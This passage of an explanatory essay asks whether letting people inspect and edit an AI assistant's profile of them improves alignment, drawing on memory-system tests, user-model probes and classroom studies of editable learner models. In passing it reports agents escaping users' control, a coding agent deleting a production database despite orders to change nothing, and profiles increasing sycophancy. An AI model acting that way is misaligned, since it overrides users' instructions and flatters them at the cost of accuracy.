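# Does letting people inspect and edit an AI assistant's model of them improve alignment?

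## What an assistant's model of its user is, and how people can see and change it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini adapt their answers to the person asking. To do this, they use a *user model*, which is everything a system stores or internally represents about one user, from a name and a job to guesses about income or expertise. Several assistants now show people part of that model in ordinary sentences and let them correct it. Whether this makes the assistants serve people better depends on whether people look at the model, whether they correct what is wrong, whether the system follows the correction, and whether its behaviour then improves.

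Letting people inspect and edit an AI assistant's model of them can improve alignment, within limits. People know facts about themselves that no system can work out from their questions, and correcting a fact can lead to a better answer. But the person has to notice the error, and even then the system may not make the correction. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the software that gives AI agents a memory, sent five memory systems requests to change or delete stored information. No system made more than 3.66% of the requested changes or 47% of the requested deletions. None of the five was the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the requests went through chat, not through a page where users edit the entries themselves. Even a successful edit can make things worse, because people are sometimes wrong about themselves and because an assistant with a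 fuller picture of someone may also flatter them more. The case for editable profiles is therefore strongest for facts the user knows best, such as their address or diet, and weakest for judgements of their ability.

### Where the user model sits

A language model by itself carries nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the software around it has to store information about the user and supply it again later. In the simplest arrangement, a program extracts short statements from what the user types, such as "has a nut allergy", and stores them. When the user asks something new, the program searches for relevant statements and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model processes before it answers. The model then handles the nut allergy much as if the user had just mentioned it.

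According to OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming* (June 2026), the saved memories ChatGPT introduced in April 2024 depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip, and tended to go stale. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and combines what matters from them. The 2026 version builds on that process and shows users the result as a summary that they can add to or correct. Google began to roll out a similar summary for Gemini in November 2026 (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, 2026).

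A summary like this is a *text profile*, the part of a user model that a person can read in ordinary language. The assistant may also draw on information that isn't in the summary. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually.

The part of an assistant's user model that a person cannot read is the *hidden user model*. It consists of activations, the long lists of numbers that the language model computes as it works through a conversation. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, tried to display this hidden model to users. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of an open Llama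 2 chat model, and they reported accuracies of 94 to 98%. They could also shift the activations towards those for a different sort of user. When they asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After they set the hidden user model to low socioeconomic status, it answered that no direct flights were available.

The probe accuracies alone cannot establish that the model has a picture of its user, according to Garg (2026). In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg trained a classifier on only the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without using a language model, and it identified the four attributes with 92 to 98% accuracy. Language models had written the conversations while playing, say, a child or a person with little schooling, so the wording itself contained many clues. Garg adds that this does not show that the model lacks a picture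 of its user. The Hawaii result does not depend on the probe scores, because it came from changing the activations and observing the answer.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is who the model takes the user to be, which may not be who the user is. Their method therefore needs no true labels. They gave a model a conversation, asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, and used its answers as the training target. One trainable matrix compressed the model's activations into a vector of 128 numbers. A second matrix wrote that vector into another copy of the model, which had not seen the conversation. Training adjusted both matrices until the second copy gave the same answers about the user as the first. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the vector flipped the model's answers about the chosen attribute 78% of the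 time, compared with 21% for the same shift applied to the raw activations and 13% for a shift in a random direction. However, shifting the vector also flipped answers about other attributes 37% of the time. In one of their examples, changing the inferred income from middle to low moves travel advice towards cheaper options.

Holmov and colleagues tested three small models, each with seven or eight billion parameters. If large assistants work the same way, a user who deletes "low income" from a text profile removes only one source of that inference, and the model can still infer it again from the next conversation.

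### Memories and inferences

A text profile can hold both memories and inferences, and the difference affects what a correction can achieve. A *memory* is a stored item taken from what the user said. An *inference* is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond what they said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who asks an assistant to help draft an email to her manager requesting sick leave. "Asked for help with a sick-leave email" would be a memory. A language model can also plausibly guess her role at work, how she gets on with her manager and the state of her health, though she has mentioned none of these, and those guesses would be inferences. In an illustration from the same study, a user mentions that she can still send a client handoff that evening, and the software infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel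 work pressure while sick.

Alice can check the memory against her own message, but she can check the inference only against her own sense of herself. If she deletes the inference, the message that prompted it stays in the chat.

### A profile with five lines

Suppose an assistant keeps the following text profile of Carol, an invented user. It is November.

1. Teaches chemistry at a secondary school.
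2. Is vegetarian.
3. Is training for a half-marathon in May.
4. Takes an antidepressant.
5. Is an experienced investor.

Carol would leave the first line alone because it is right. The second line is wrong, since she asked for vegetarian recipes twice only because her brother was coming to stay. It is an *over-inference*, a claim about a user that the evidence does not support. She could delete it or replace it with "cooks vegetarian food when her brother visits", which takes more work but leaves the assistant better informed.

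The half-marathon line was true in March but is now out of date. Carol might delete it or put it in the past tense, unless the system updates it first. OpenAI says its newer memory rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past one once the date has passed.

The line about the antidepressant is true, and Carol supplied the fact herself while asking about side effects, but she doesn't want it there. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories, some of which, such as emotionally vulnerable experiences, fall outside the usual lists of sensitive data. They recruited only people who had had such an experience, so the study doesn't show how common it is. Carol could delete the line, or keep it and ask the assistant not to bring it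 up. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option reduces later references but leaves the original source in place, according to OpenAI. Anthropic keeps health and similar subjects out of Claude's memory by default and lets users switch them on, so the line might never have appeared there.

The last line, which says Carol is an experienced investor, is wrong but flattering. She once pasted in a question about options trading for her brother-in-law. When she reads the line, she may correct it, leave it because it does no obvious harm, or come to believe it is partly true. She might equally have typed the line in herself.

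Researchers often cannot tell which entries in a real user's profile are wrong, so they sometimes add a false one, called a *planted error*, to see whether the user corrects it. In a *simulated edit*, researchers or a program change the profile without involving the person it describes, then observe what the system does next. Because the first method tests users and the second tests the system, we can infer little about one from a good result on the other.

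### From looking to editing

Much of the vocabulary for what Carol can do with her profile comes from teaching software. A tutoring program keeps a model of what each student knows, which is called an *open learner model* if the program shows it to the student. Designers of these systems arrange them by how much control the student has. At one end, the student can only *inspect* the model, or see what it contains. A little further along, the student can also add evidence, which the program weighs with the rest of its evidence.

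A student can try to *persuade* the program by disputing an entry and backing up the challenge, typically by answering a few questions on the topic. The program then decides whether to change its estimate. When the two *negotiate*, either side can challenge an entry, offer evidence, ask for an explanation or propose a compromise. One early system recorded both opinions when the discussion ended without agreement. The student has the most control when they can *edit* the model directly, because the change stands whatever the program's own estimate was.

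A system is *scrutable* when its user can find out what its model of them contains, why, and how to change it. An edit button alone is not enough. Carol could delete "is vegetarian" without learning that the assistant had inferred it from two recipes, or that a third might lead it to infer the same thing again.

How much control users should have over an entry in the model depends on the entry. Carol should clearly have the final say on her diet. Before accepting "experienced investor", a tutor would want to ask her a couple of questions about bonds. That approach has some merit, but an assistant that tested its users before accepting what they said about themselves would be tiresome to use.

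Corrections made in conversation are hard to place on this scale. To the user, "I'm not vegetarian, please fix that" is an edit, but the software has to interpret the sentence, find the right entry and decide what to do with it. The user therefore isn't guaranteed the final say, and the 3.66% in HEAMS shows how badly this can fail. Asking an assistant what it remembers is a similarly imperfect substitute for reading the entries. The systems that Goel and colleagues compared scored between 65.9% and 84% on a test of how completely and accurately agents described the contents of their memory.

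Learner models are one of the closest long-studied parallels, because students have been inspecting and disputing them for decades. But they are meant to teach, so a student who learns something by arguing over a wrong entry has gained even if the entry never changes. Recommender systems, which choose films, music or news for people, are the other close parallel, because some let users rewrite the profile used to make those choices. They are meant to predict what a person will pick or enjoy, whereas an assistant also gives advice, states facts and carries out tasks.

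### Three senses of alignment

Better alignment can mean three things, and an edit may improve one while worsening another. First, the assistant can follow the user's stated wishes, including those written in the profile. Second, it can serve the user's considered interests, meaning what they would want on reflection if they knew the relevant facts. Third, it can act honestly and fairly, by telling the truth whoever is asking and not treating people worse because of the group it has put them in.

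Correcting the vegetarian line raises no conflict, because Carol gets restaurant suggestions she can enjoy and nobody is worse off. The antidepressant line is harder. Carol wants it deleted and has a real interest in privacy, but if she asks next month whether St John's wort would help her mood, the assistant will lack the fact that should prompt it to warn her that the herb interacts dangerously with many antidepressants. A careful assistant would warn everybody, which is an argument for not relying too heavily on profiles. The conflict is sharper with the investor line. If Carol leaves it in, or adds it herself, the assistant may act on her description by using more jargon and dropping the cautions about putting all her savings into one fund.

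A profile can make it harder for an assistant to be honest, because it gives the assistant something to agree with. *Sycophancy* means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to an increase in one form of it, excessive agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout. If Carol added her political views to get more relevant news, she might also get a friendlier account of her own party's tax plan. Removing errors from the profile may not fix this, because the sycophancy may not depend on whether the profile is accurate. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) gave nine models randomly assembled user traits, so that any effect would come from having a profile rather than from a particular trait.

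The example of flights to Hawaii shows the same conflict on a smaller scale. A traveller on a tight budget could reasonably use a dashboard like the one Chen and colleagues built to make the chatbot treat them as someone with little money. They would want cheaper suggestions, but the chatbot could also give them false information about which flights exist.

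## Why editing might or might not bring an assistant closer to what people want

Systems that adapt to people learn mostly from behaviour, which is ambiguous. Someone who rates *The Hangover* badly may dislike comedies, drunkenness, or films about the young. *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* (Radlinski, Balog and colleagues, 2022) includes that film in an invented example, where a recommender uses nine ratings to write a short summary of a user's taste. The summary says, among other things, that the user dislikes romantic comedies. The user changes this to say they dislike films about drunken behaviour, and adds that they do like "more refined romantic comedies". The recommender then stops suggesting *The Waterboy* and starts suggesting *Roman Holiday*. Getting the same result by rating more films could take a long time.

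### The case for a profile in plain words

Radlinski and colleagues propose a recommender with two parts. The first turns a user's ratings, reviews and viewing history into a summary short enough to read. The second chooses films or events from that summary alone. Most recommenders instead represent the user as a vector, a list of numbers that the user can't interpret.

If a recommender relies only on a written profile of the user, the user can see every criterion it applies and delete any they object to. This helps when a passing interest keeps filling someone's recommendations long after it has faded. Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan (2019) point out in *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* that a user whose tastes have changed would usually have to revise many ratings to shift the results much. Deleting a sentence from a profile is easier. A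 written profile can also record what someone would like to watch in future, which a log of past viewing cannot, and the user can take it to another service. Once people see that their edits work, they have a reason to tell the system more, and it can rely less on guesses from clicks.

According to *SteerEval* (2026), a framework for testing recommenders that work from text, most studies have found these recommenders about as accurate as conventional ones, and sometimes more accurate.

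The case for editing is, if anything, stronger for an assistant, because much of what matters to its answers is hard to infer from a person's behaviour. Carol's two requests for vegetarian recipes could mean that she is vegetarian, is cooking for a vegetarian guest or is trying to spend less on meat, and she can say which in a sentence.

Radlinski and colleagues offered a proposal, though, with only a small demonstration. They gave LaMDA, a Google language model, three descriptions of film tastes with matching suggestions, then asked it to suggest films for new descriptions, such as funny films about space exploration. Its suggestions were mostly sensible. But each description covered a single taste, and they didn't edit any of the descriptions to see whether the suggestions improved.

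### What people are owed

Two decades earlier, Judy Kay's *Learner Control* (2001) argued that students should be able to see and change what teaching software records about them. Some of Kay's reasons are practical. Students can catch errors, which answers the complaint that adaptive systems infer too much from too little. Programmers are more accountable if they know that students will read the model. Without a readable model, a student may also be trying to work out how the program behaves while the program keeps changing to suit the student. But the first reason Kay lists is that people should have access to and control over personal information, and that would hold even if no student ever made a model more accurate. Kay was still arguing for this access and control in *Scrutability, Control and Learner Models* (2021).

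Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagines Jane, who reads an electronic newspaper that selects stories for her. A reader who knows this will naturally wonder what other people see and whether she is missing something. Kay's strongest reason for scrutability is that users should be able to feel in control. Cheverst, Byun and colleagues (2005), in *Exploring Issues of User Model Transparency and Proactive Behaviour*, discuss an office control system and similarly argue that software that acts unprompted should not surprise or frustrate people, so they should be able to examine the rules it has learned about them.

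Kay also cites the European data protection directive of 1995, which entitled people to an "intelligible form of the data undergoing processing" and any available information about its source. The General Data Protection Regulation, which replaced the directive in 2018, gives people in the EU the right to see their personal data and have inaccurate data corrected.

A feeling of control is a poor test of whether editing helps, since edit boxes that change nothing might also produce it. The argument that people have a right to see and correct their profiles is stronger. We let patients see their medical records and ask for corrections without first requiring a trial to show that this makes the records more accurate on average. An assistant's profile of someone can be just as intimate. Most people seldom use this right, but that doesn't count against it. Kay expects learners to go for very long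 periods without touching their models, and asks only that they can take control when they choose to.

The right gives Carol a strong claim to read every line of her profile and to delete the one about her antidepressant. It gives her less support for entering "experienced investor", because a right to have inaccurate data corrected doesn't include a right to add it. An assistant could also honour the right in full without giving better advice.

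### Why people may edit badly

People don't always know themselves well enough to correct a profile. Kay accepts that students may rate their own knowledge too high or too low, and that anyone who controls a model can fill it with inaccurate information. Tanimoto treats student control and the validity of the model as competing objectives for a designer to reconcile in *Dimensions of Transparency in Open Learner Models*. Radlinski and colleagues suggest that many people would struggle to describe their tastes beyond "I like sci-fi", and that picking from ready-made phrases might work better than writing from scratch. Vanity can also distort an edit, as it might with Carol's "experienced investor" line.

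People also choose differently from how they say they would. Someone may edit their profile to say they like documentaries and then spend the evening watching a dating show. If we score the profile by how well it predicts the next click, the edit has made it worse. But the viewer may have made the edit because they want to watch fewer dating shows, and Radlinski and colleagues count the chance to record such aspirations as a benefit. Prediction scores can't show whether the edit was a mistake, because that depends on whether the system should serve the habit or the aspiration.

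Editing also takes effort. A longer profile can hold more of what matters, but it takes longer to read and check. Radlinski and colleagues think people will bother only if the work is minimal and the improvement shows quickly. Kay warns that extra control may distract students from learning, and that some would rather leave that control to the teacher. Radlinski and colleagues also report that users of early document-filtering systems could edit their profiles but failed to improve their results, and they suspect this was because the profiles were made of keywords.

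Even a perfect edit may have little effect if the text is only part of what the system uses. The recommender that Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan built also used numerical weights that its text summary left out. Making the text the only input solves this, but limits the system to what the text contains. The profiles in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (2024) missed preferences that users seldom mentioned in their reviews, and the vast majority listed no dislikes because most of the reviews were favourable. Radlinski and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender may need some information outside the text, such as which films the user has already seen. Assistants also use past chats and hidden user models, so they are much further from relying on profile text alone.

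### From looking to a better answer

An edit improves an assistant only if five things happen in turn:

1. The person looks at the profile.
2. They notice an entry that is wrong.
3. They make the right change.
4. The system follows the change.
5. Its answers get better as a result.

The probability that the whole sequence succeeds is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose, for illustration, that half of users look, those who look notice half of the errors, and each of the other three steps succeeds 80% of the time. Then only about 13% of errors lead to a better answer (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.128), even though each step succeeds at least half the time.

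The share of errors that editing fixes can't exceed the success rate of the weakest step in the process. If an assistant followed corrections no better than the memory systems in HEAMS, fewer than one in 25 corrections would take effect, even for people who read every line and spotted every error. A clearer profile page would help them little until the software followed corrections more reliably.

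The fourth step can also fail when assistants carry out tasks. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines incidents in which AI agents escaped their users' control. In 45 of 81, control failed within the conversation, and the user's attempts to redirect the agent failed too. These incidents were all failures, so they can't show how often corrections fail in general. People have fewer chances to step in when agents work unattended, so they have to rely more on limits they set beforehand. A text profile is an obvious place for these limits, but an agent can still break them. A company founder reported that Replit's coding agent deleted a production database after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

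At the last step, the system may follow a correct edit without giving a better answer. Correcting the entry about Carol's diet won't improve the answers to her tax questions, and even an accurate entry can make the assistant more sycophantic.

### When editing makes a profile worse

The chain follows only the entries that were wrong to begin with. People can also spoil entries that were right.

Let e be the share of entries that are wrong, c the share of those that users fix, and d the share of right entries that users spoil. After editing, e(1 − c) of the entries are still wrong and (1 − e)d are newly wrong. The new error rate is therefore

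e(1 − c) + (1 − e)d

and it is lower than e only if ec is greater than (1 − e)d. In words, editing helps only if people fix more entries than they spoil.

If users fix half of the wrong entries (c = 0.5) and spoil a tenth of the right ones (d = 0.1), editing lowers the error rate only when more than one entry in six is wrong. These values are illustrative, not measured. When 20 of every 100 entries are wrong, users fix 10 and spoil 8 of the 80 right ones, so the error rate falls from 20% to 18%. When only 10 are wrong, the same users fix 5 and spoil 9, so the error rate rises from 10% to 14%, because they have fewer wrong entries to fix and more right ones to spoil.

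The more accurate a system's profiles are, the more careful users have to be for their edits to help. When 5% of entries are wrong, editing helps only if the share of wrong entries that users fix is more than 19 times the share of right entries they spoil.

The case for removing the edit button depends on the kind of entry, because d, the share of correct entries that users spoil, varies a great deal. Hardly anyone gets their own address wrong. If users spoil 1% of correct entries and fix half of the wrong ones, editing makes the model more accurate once more than about 2% of entries are wrong. For a wish, such as "prefers short answers", d is zero by definition if we take the user's stated wishes as the standard. It is likely to be highest for judgements of ability, where vanity and poor self-knowledge can both lead users to change correct entries.

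The rule also weights every entry equally, though a missing nut allergy matters more than a dozen wrong film preferences. Adding the allergy could outweigh the harm from several careless edits elsewhere.

### An edit as evidence

A system can treat an edit as strong evidence of what someone wants while leaving open how it applies in a new situation. Designers therefore don't have to choose between obeying every edit to the letter and ignoring the ones they distrust. Two lines of work on robots show how a system might do this.

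*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a goal that the human knows and the robot has to learn. Both gain if the human teaches the robot, even when teaching means passing up a small reward.

In one of their examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Two paperclips are worth 1.04, slightly more than the 1.00 for one of each. But a robot that assumes the human is making what they like best will take two paperclips as a sign of a strong preference and make 90 more, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of both,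 worth 50, so the human does better by sending this more useful signal.

People may edit their profiles to change the answers they get rather than to describe themselves accurately. For example, someone who knows a subject fairly well may write "beginner" because they want plainer explanations. That edit is excellent evidence of the answers they want, even though it is poor evidence of what they know.

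*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to goals that people write down. In its example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot takes her instructions literally, it may later drive through lava.

Their method treats what Alice wrote as an observation about her true goal. It assumes that she is more likely to write instructions that lead to behaviour that serves this goal well in the setting she had in mind. Her instructions would have worked equally well on her test ground whether or not she minded lava, so the fact that she didn't mention lava is no evidence that she doesn't mind it. In simulations, a robot that used this method with cautious planning went round the lava.

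People also write profile entries with a particular setting in mind. Suppose Carol is planning a chemistry lesson and, tired of reminders about goggles, adds "skip the safety warnings" to her profile. Later she asks about St John's wort. "Skip the laboratory warnings" would have had the same effect on her chemistry questions, so the assistant can't tell from her edit which she meant. It should stop mentioning goggles but still warn her that St John's wort can interact dangerously with antidepressants.

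An edit also has to outweigh the evidence the system already holds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show what can happen when a robot treats a person's actions only as steps in a task. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human has one of two shapes in mind. At one stage, only a block at the side helps build shape A, while a block at the side or on top helps build shape B. If the robot starts with probability b that the human wants A, a block at the side can raise this to at most 2b/(1 + b). A starting probability of 0.25 rises to at most 0.4, so the robot still builds B. Whenever b is below one third, a human who wants A cannot prevent this with any move.

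The solution is for the robot to treat the move as a deliberate message. Someone who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side suggests the person wants A.

The same arithmetic applies to dinner orders. Suppose an assistant gives a 25% probability that Carol's brother is vegetarian, and assumes that vegetarians always order the vegetable curry while meat-eaters order it half the time. If he orders the curry, the probability rises to 40%. If he writes "I'm vegetarian" in his profile, the assistant should clearly give that statement more weight than another curry order.

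Some would say that a user's edit should always override what the assistant has inferred, because a system that overrules edits defeats the purpose of offering them. If Carol deletes "is vegetarian" and the assistant keeps using her old recipe requests as evidence without telling her, she can't tell whether the edit did anything, so she has little reason to make another. The profile page also misleads her about what shapes the answers, and her right to correct the record does little for her.

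A serious argument on the other side comes from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which proves that when people sometimes give mistaken orders, a robot that infers their preferences from all their orders can do better on average than one that obeys each order. But the proof assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. In simulations where that model left out things the person cared about, the robot could do worse than one that simply obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should, for now, err on the side of obedience.

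That conclusion applies especially to profiles. People often edit a profile because they know something it lacks, and the system's own estimate is least reliable in those cases.

Much of the conflict goes away if the system records where each entry came from. Kay recommends keeping what learners say about themselves apart from what the software observes as they solve problems. Personis, a software framework for user models, stores each piece of evidence and works out a value only when a program requests one, using a rule the designer can choose. One rule could let Carol's latest statement about her diet override everything else, while another could keep her opinion of her investing skill alongside the evidence from her questions. Radlinski and colleagues suggest dividing the profile into preferences the user has stated or confirmed and unchecked inferences.

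Under this arrangement, Carol's deletion of "is vegetarian" would be final. If an edit is unclear, as with the safety warnings, the assistant could ask her what she meant. This takes a moment longer but lets her decide.

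## Classroom experiments with learner models that students can see and change

Teaching software is one of the few settings where researchers can check people's edits against something other than self-reports. The program builds a model of each student's knowledge from their answers to test questions, so researchers can check whether an edit fits those answers. They can also plant errors in the model.

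### Twenty students, two planted errors each

Britland, in *Accuracy of a Learner's Edits, to Their Learner Model* (2010), tested an editable learner model with 20 students at the University of Birmingham. They had all passed a first-year course in the programming language C and were now in their fourth year or taking a master's degree. A program asked them multiple-choice questions on six topics. It used a student's last five answers on a topic to produce a sentence that began "You believe", followed by a claim about C that could be true or false. A five-point scale below the sentence ran from "believe" to "not believe". Students could move the setting to any point on the scale, and the program accepted every change.

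Britland had also built two errors into each student's model without telling the student. On one topic, the student's answers showed that they understood, but the model listed a misconception. On another, their answers showed a misconception, but the model listed the correct belief.

Fifteen of the 20 students moved the false misconception towards "not believe", and eight of those moved it all the way. None of the students changed the false credit.

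An earlier set of experiments had the same result. Bull, Dong and colleagues (2008), in *Can Students Edit their Learner Model Appropriately*, also planted both kinds of error. Britland, who worked on that study too, says students had some success in removing misconceptions wrongly attributed to them but left false credit for knowledge in place. Students in the earlier experiments had coarser controls, such as a drop-down menu. Britland thought the later study's longer scale might lead people to make a small, cautious correction to the false credit, but it didn't.

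The students changed much else in their models. By the end, the models listed an average of 3.85 of the six topics as known, but the students' test answers supported only 2.15. One student's final model listed five topics as known, although the student's answers showed knowledge of only one.

The 3.85 figure appears to include the false credit that every student left in place. One student, whose only edit correctly removed the false misconception, still ended up with three topics instead of two. The planted errors that students didn't fix account for roughly 0.75 of the 1.7 extra topics, and the students' other edits account for the remaining one or so.

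Those other edits matter more than the planted errors for judging whether the edit button helped. In Britland's tables, students changed 35 of the 80 entries on the four topics that the software had not altered. If each of those changes counts as a new error, editing raised the number of entries that disagreed with the test answers from 40 to 60 out of 120, making the models less accurate overall.

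### What the students thought they were correcting

The obvious explanation for the students' edits is vanity. Fifteen of the 20 students made themselves look stronger, and 48 of the 51 entries they changed moved towards the right answer about C. Before they started, 11 students rated their knowledge of C higher than their test answers indicated, and none rated it lower, though this comparison is shaky because it sets a five-point rating against a count of topics. People often accept flattering descriptions of themselves in other settings, so it would not be surprising if they did here.

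But the students may have been judging whether the statements about C were correct, paying little attention to the words "You believe". For example, if the model displayed "You believe that the first element of an array has index 1", a student who knows that the first index in C is 0 will want to click "not believe" because the statement about arrays is wrong. They may do this even if they made the same mistake in the test. If the statement gave the index as 0, a student would see nothing to fix, even if they had got it wrong ten minutes earlier. Britland makes a similar point with E = mc², which many people recognise as correct but can't explain.

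False credit might also survive for a less psychological reason. You need to know something about pointers to notice that you don't understand them.

The tables allow a rough test of whether students could tell a misconception planted in their learner model from one they really held. Their answers suggest they held about 57 real misconceptions on the four topics that Britland hadn't tampered with. They made 32 edits towards the right answer on those topics, so they disowned at most 56% of their real misconceptions, compared with 75% of the planted ones. This gap is the experiment's only evidence that students recognised an error about themselves, and with 20 people it isn't much. Vanity could also explain the gap, as could students correcting the C.

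The students could also read teaching material before they edited. Each topic had a button that opened a short explanation, and 17 of the 20 students used at least one. In the questionnaire, ten said they had used the material to check what they knew or to edit the model, and one wrote of wanting to "show my new understanding". If a student read about arrays, understood them and then changed the entry, the edit was right and the test answers were out of date. The count of 60 errors would then be too high. A second quiz after the editing would have shown whether this happened, but the study didn't include one.

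The order could also have mattered. The false misconception always came first and the false credit always last, when students may have been tired or keen to leave. But students still made eight edits to the topic just before the last one, so tiredness alone seems unlikely to explain why they made none to the last. Britland suggests repeating the study with the order switched.

In a paper appended to the thesis, Britland and three co-authors describe a course in which 18 students could edit their learner models until the deadline. The model counted for 5% of the final mark, so students could gain by overstating their knowledge. Only one used the edit button to claim knowledge that the software hadn't verified. The group was small, and students may have seen a false claim as cheating in a way they wouldn't in an anonymous laptop exercise. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea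 that people mostly use an edit button to overstate what they know. I would put more weight on the students having corrected the C.

The difference matters for Carol's profile because "Is an experienced investor" is a claim only about Carol, with no statement about bonds that she could recognise as true or false. If the students acted out of vanity, Carol might leave that line uncorrected too. If they were correcting the C, we can infer little about what Carol would do. Either way, all 20 people left a false credit in place, which is a good reason to plant the same kind of error in an assistant's profile.

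### Looking at the model, and changing it, in real courses

Students edit their learner models much less in ordinary courses than in Britland's experiment, where they had a laptop in front of them and nothing else to do. The paper appended to the thesis also covers 135 students who had an editable learner model for two terms and made very few edits at any point.

Some learners never look at a system's model of them, even when they can. Czarkowski and Kay, at the University of Sydney, built a series of teaching systems that adapted their pages to each reader. *Bringing Scrutability to Adaptive Hypertext Teaching* (2000) describes one that let learners see how it had adapted a page and change the student model behind it. A later version highlighted the passages it had included and gave reasons, such as that the learner's level was basic. In a field trial of the first version, 113 students registered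 and 29% explored the adaptive features, according to *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization*. Of those who explored them, 27%, or about nine students, checked what the system had included for them. The researchers thought the trial had gone fairly well and went on to build Tutor3, in which users could always see exactly what had changed for them and alter it. In 2006 they published *Giving Learners a Real Sense of Control Over Adaptivity*, and acknowledged in the rest of the title that learners might not be ready for that control.

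Students show far more interest in scores. Tacoma, Geurts and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing learning with inspectable student models*, followed 599 first-year students through an eight-week statistics course at a Dutch university. With one click, students could open a list of their scores by topic, but they could not change them. Of the 599 students, 531 opened the list at least once. They did so in a quarter of their working sessions, though the share fell from about 34% to 21% as the course went on.

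Half of these views lasted six seconds or less. When students opened only some of the categories, they picked the lowest scores 87% of the time, so they seem to have been looking for their weakest topic. Six seconds is long enough for that, but far too short to check a page of sentences about yourself. A designer could learn from page views that nearly everyone used the model, but not whether anyone would have noticed a mistake in it.

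Even close attention to a learner model may not help people spot its errors. In *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (2011), Long and Aleven surveyed 47 pupils at a high school near Pittsburgh who had used a mathematics program called Cognitive Tutor for at least three years. The program shows a bar for each skill, which grows as the estimated probability that the pupil has mastered the skill rises. Twenty-eight pupils said they looked at the bars after every problem.

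For 35 of the pupils, Long and Aleven picked one skill that the program rated high and one it rated low, then asked the pupils to rate themselves on both without seeing the bars. On a scale of one to seven, the pupils gave themselves an average of 4.97 on the high-rated skill and 5.16 on the low-rated one. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the self-ratings gave almost no indication of which skill the program had rated higher. If these pupils had been able to edit the bars, their changes might have added little but noise.

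But the students may not have known what they were rating. The survey used the same short skill names as the program, and their teacher said some of them confused even her. Only eight or nine of the 35 students gave an example of a problem that used the skill. This matters for text profiles too, since people can't correct an entry they don't understand.

Thirty of the 47 said they sometimes disagreed with the bars. The software gave them no way to say so.

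VisMod, a program by Zapata-Rivera and Greer, let children influence its model of their knowledge of cell biology. The model was a network of probabilities, with one node for the program's estimate, one for the child's own and a third that combined the two. In a study of 110 children aged 10 to 12, they tended to raise their levels more than lower them. The researchers hadn't planted any errors in the model, so some of those increases may have been accurate. Children who worked with a teacher went through the model concept by concept and changed it to match what they had discussed. Children who worked in pairs explained their models to each other but were less interested in entering their views into the program.

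### How a student and a program negotiate

Students' edits and programs' inferences can both be wrong, so a natural compromise is to have the student and the program negotiate what the learner model should say. Bull and Pain built an early system for this in the 1990s, a language-learning program called Mr Collins. For each type of sentence in the course, Mr Collins recorded its estimate of the student's understanding alongside the student's own confidence.

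If the program rates a student low on a type of sentence that the student feels sure of, the student can ask for the evidence behind the estimate. The student can then accept the estimate, propose a compromise or offer evidence in return, choosing from a menu with entries such as "I have read" and "I have forgotten". A student who thinks the estimate is too high can use the second entry. The program has the same options, so it can challenge a student who tries to raise their level without good reason.

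Only nine students took part in the study of the program Mr Collins. They challenged its model of them when they disagreed with it, and most were happy for the program to challenge them.

STyLE-OLM, a later system by Vania Dimitrova that taught financial terms, shows why such an argument can be useful in a classroom. In one exchange, a learner states that capital markets deal in short-term investments. When the program asks why, the learner answers that capital markets deal in treasury bills, which are short-term investments. The program asks for a reason for that too. The learner then opens the model, sees that it marks the belief as wrong, and checks the two halves of the reason separately. The program confirms that treasury bills are short-term investments but can't confirm that capital markets deal in them. The learner withdraws the original claim, and the program removes it from its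 record.

The first version of that entry was accurate. The learner did think that capital markets deal in short-term investments, and the entry changed because the learner came to understand otherwise. In a small study of STyLE-OLM, discussion produced models with more beliefs, and both the learners and a teacher of financial terminology approved most of these.

### The experiment with CALMsystem

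*Children's Interactions with Inspectable and Negotiated Learner Models* (Kerly and Bull, 2008) reports the clearest comparison between looking at a learner model and discussing it. Kerly and Bull gave 25 British schoolchildren aged 10 and 11 a program called CALMsystem, which covered six science topics, including evaporation. The children used it for a total of two hours, in two sessions three weeks apart.

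For each topic, the program stored two numbers between 0 and 1. One was its estimate of the child's knowledge, and the other was the child's own confidence. After each question, it updated its estimate with this rule:

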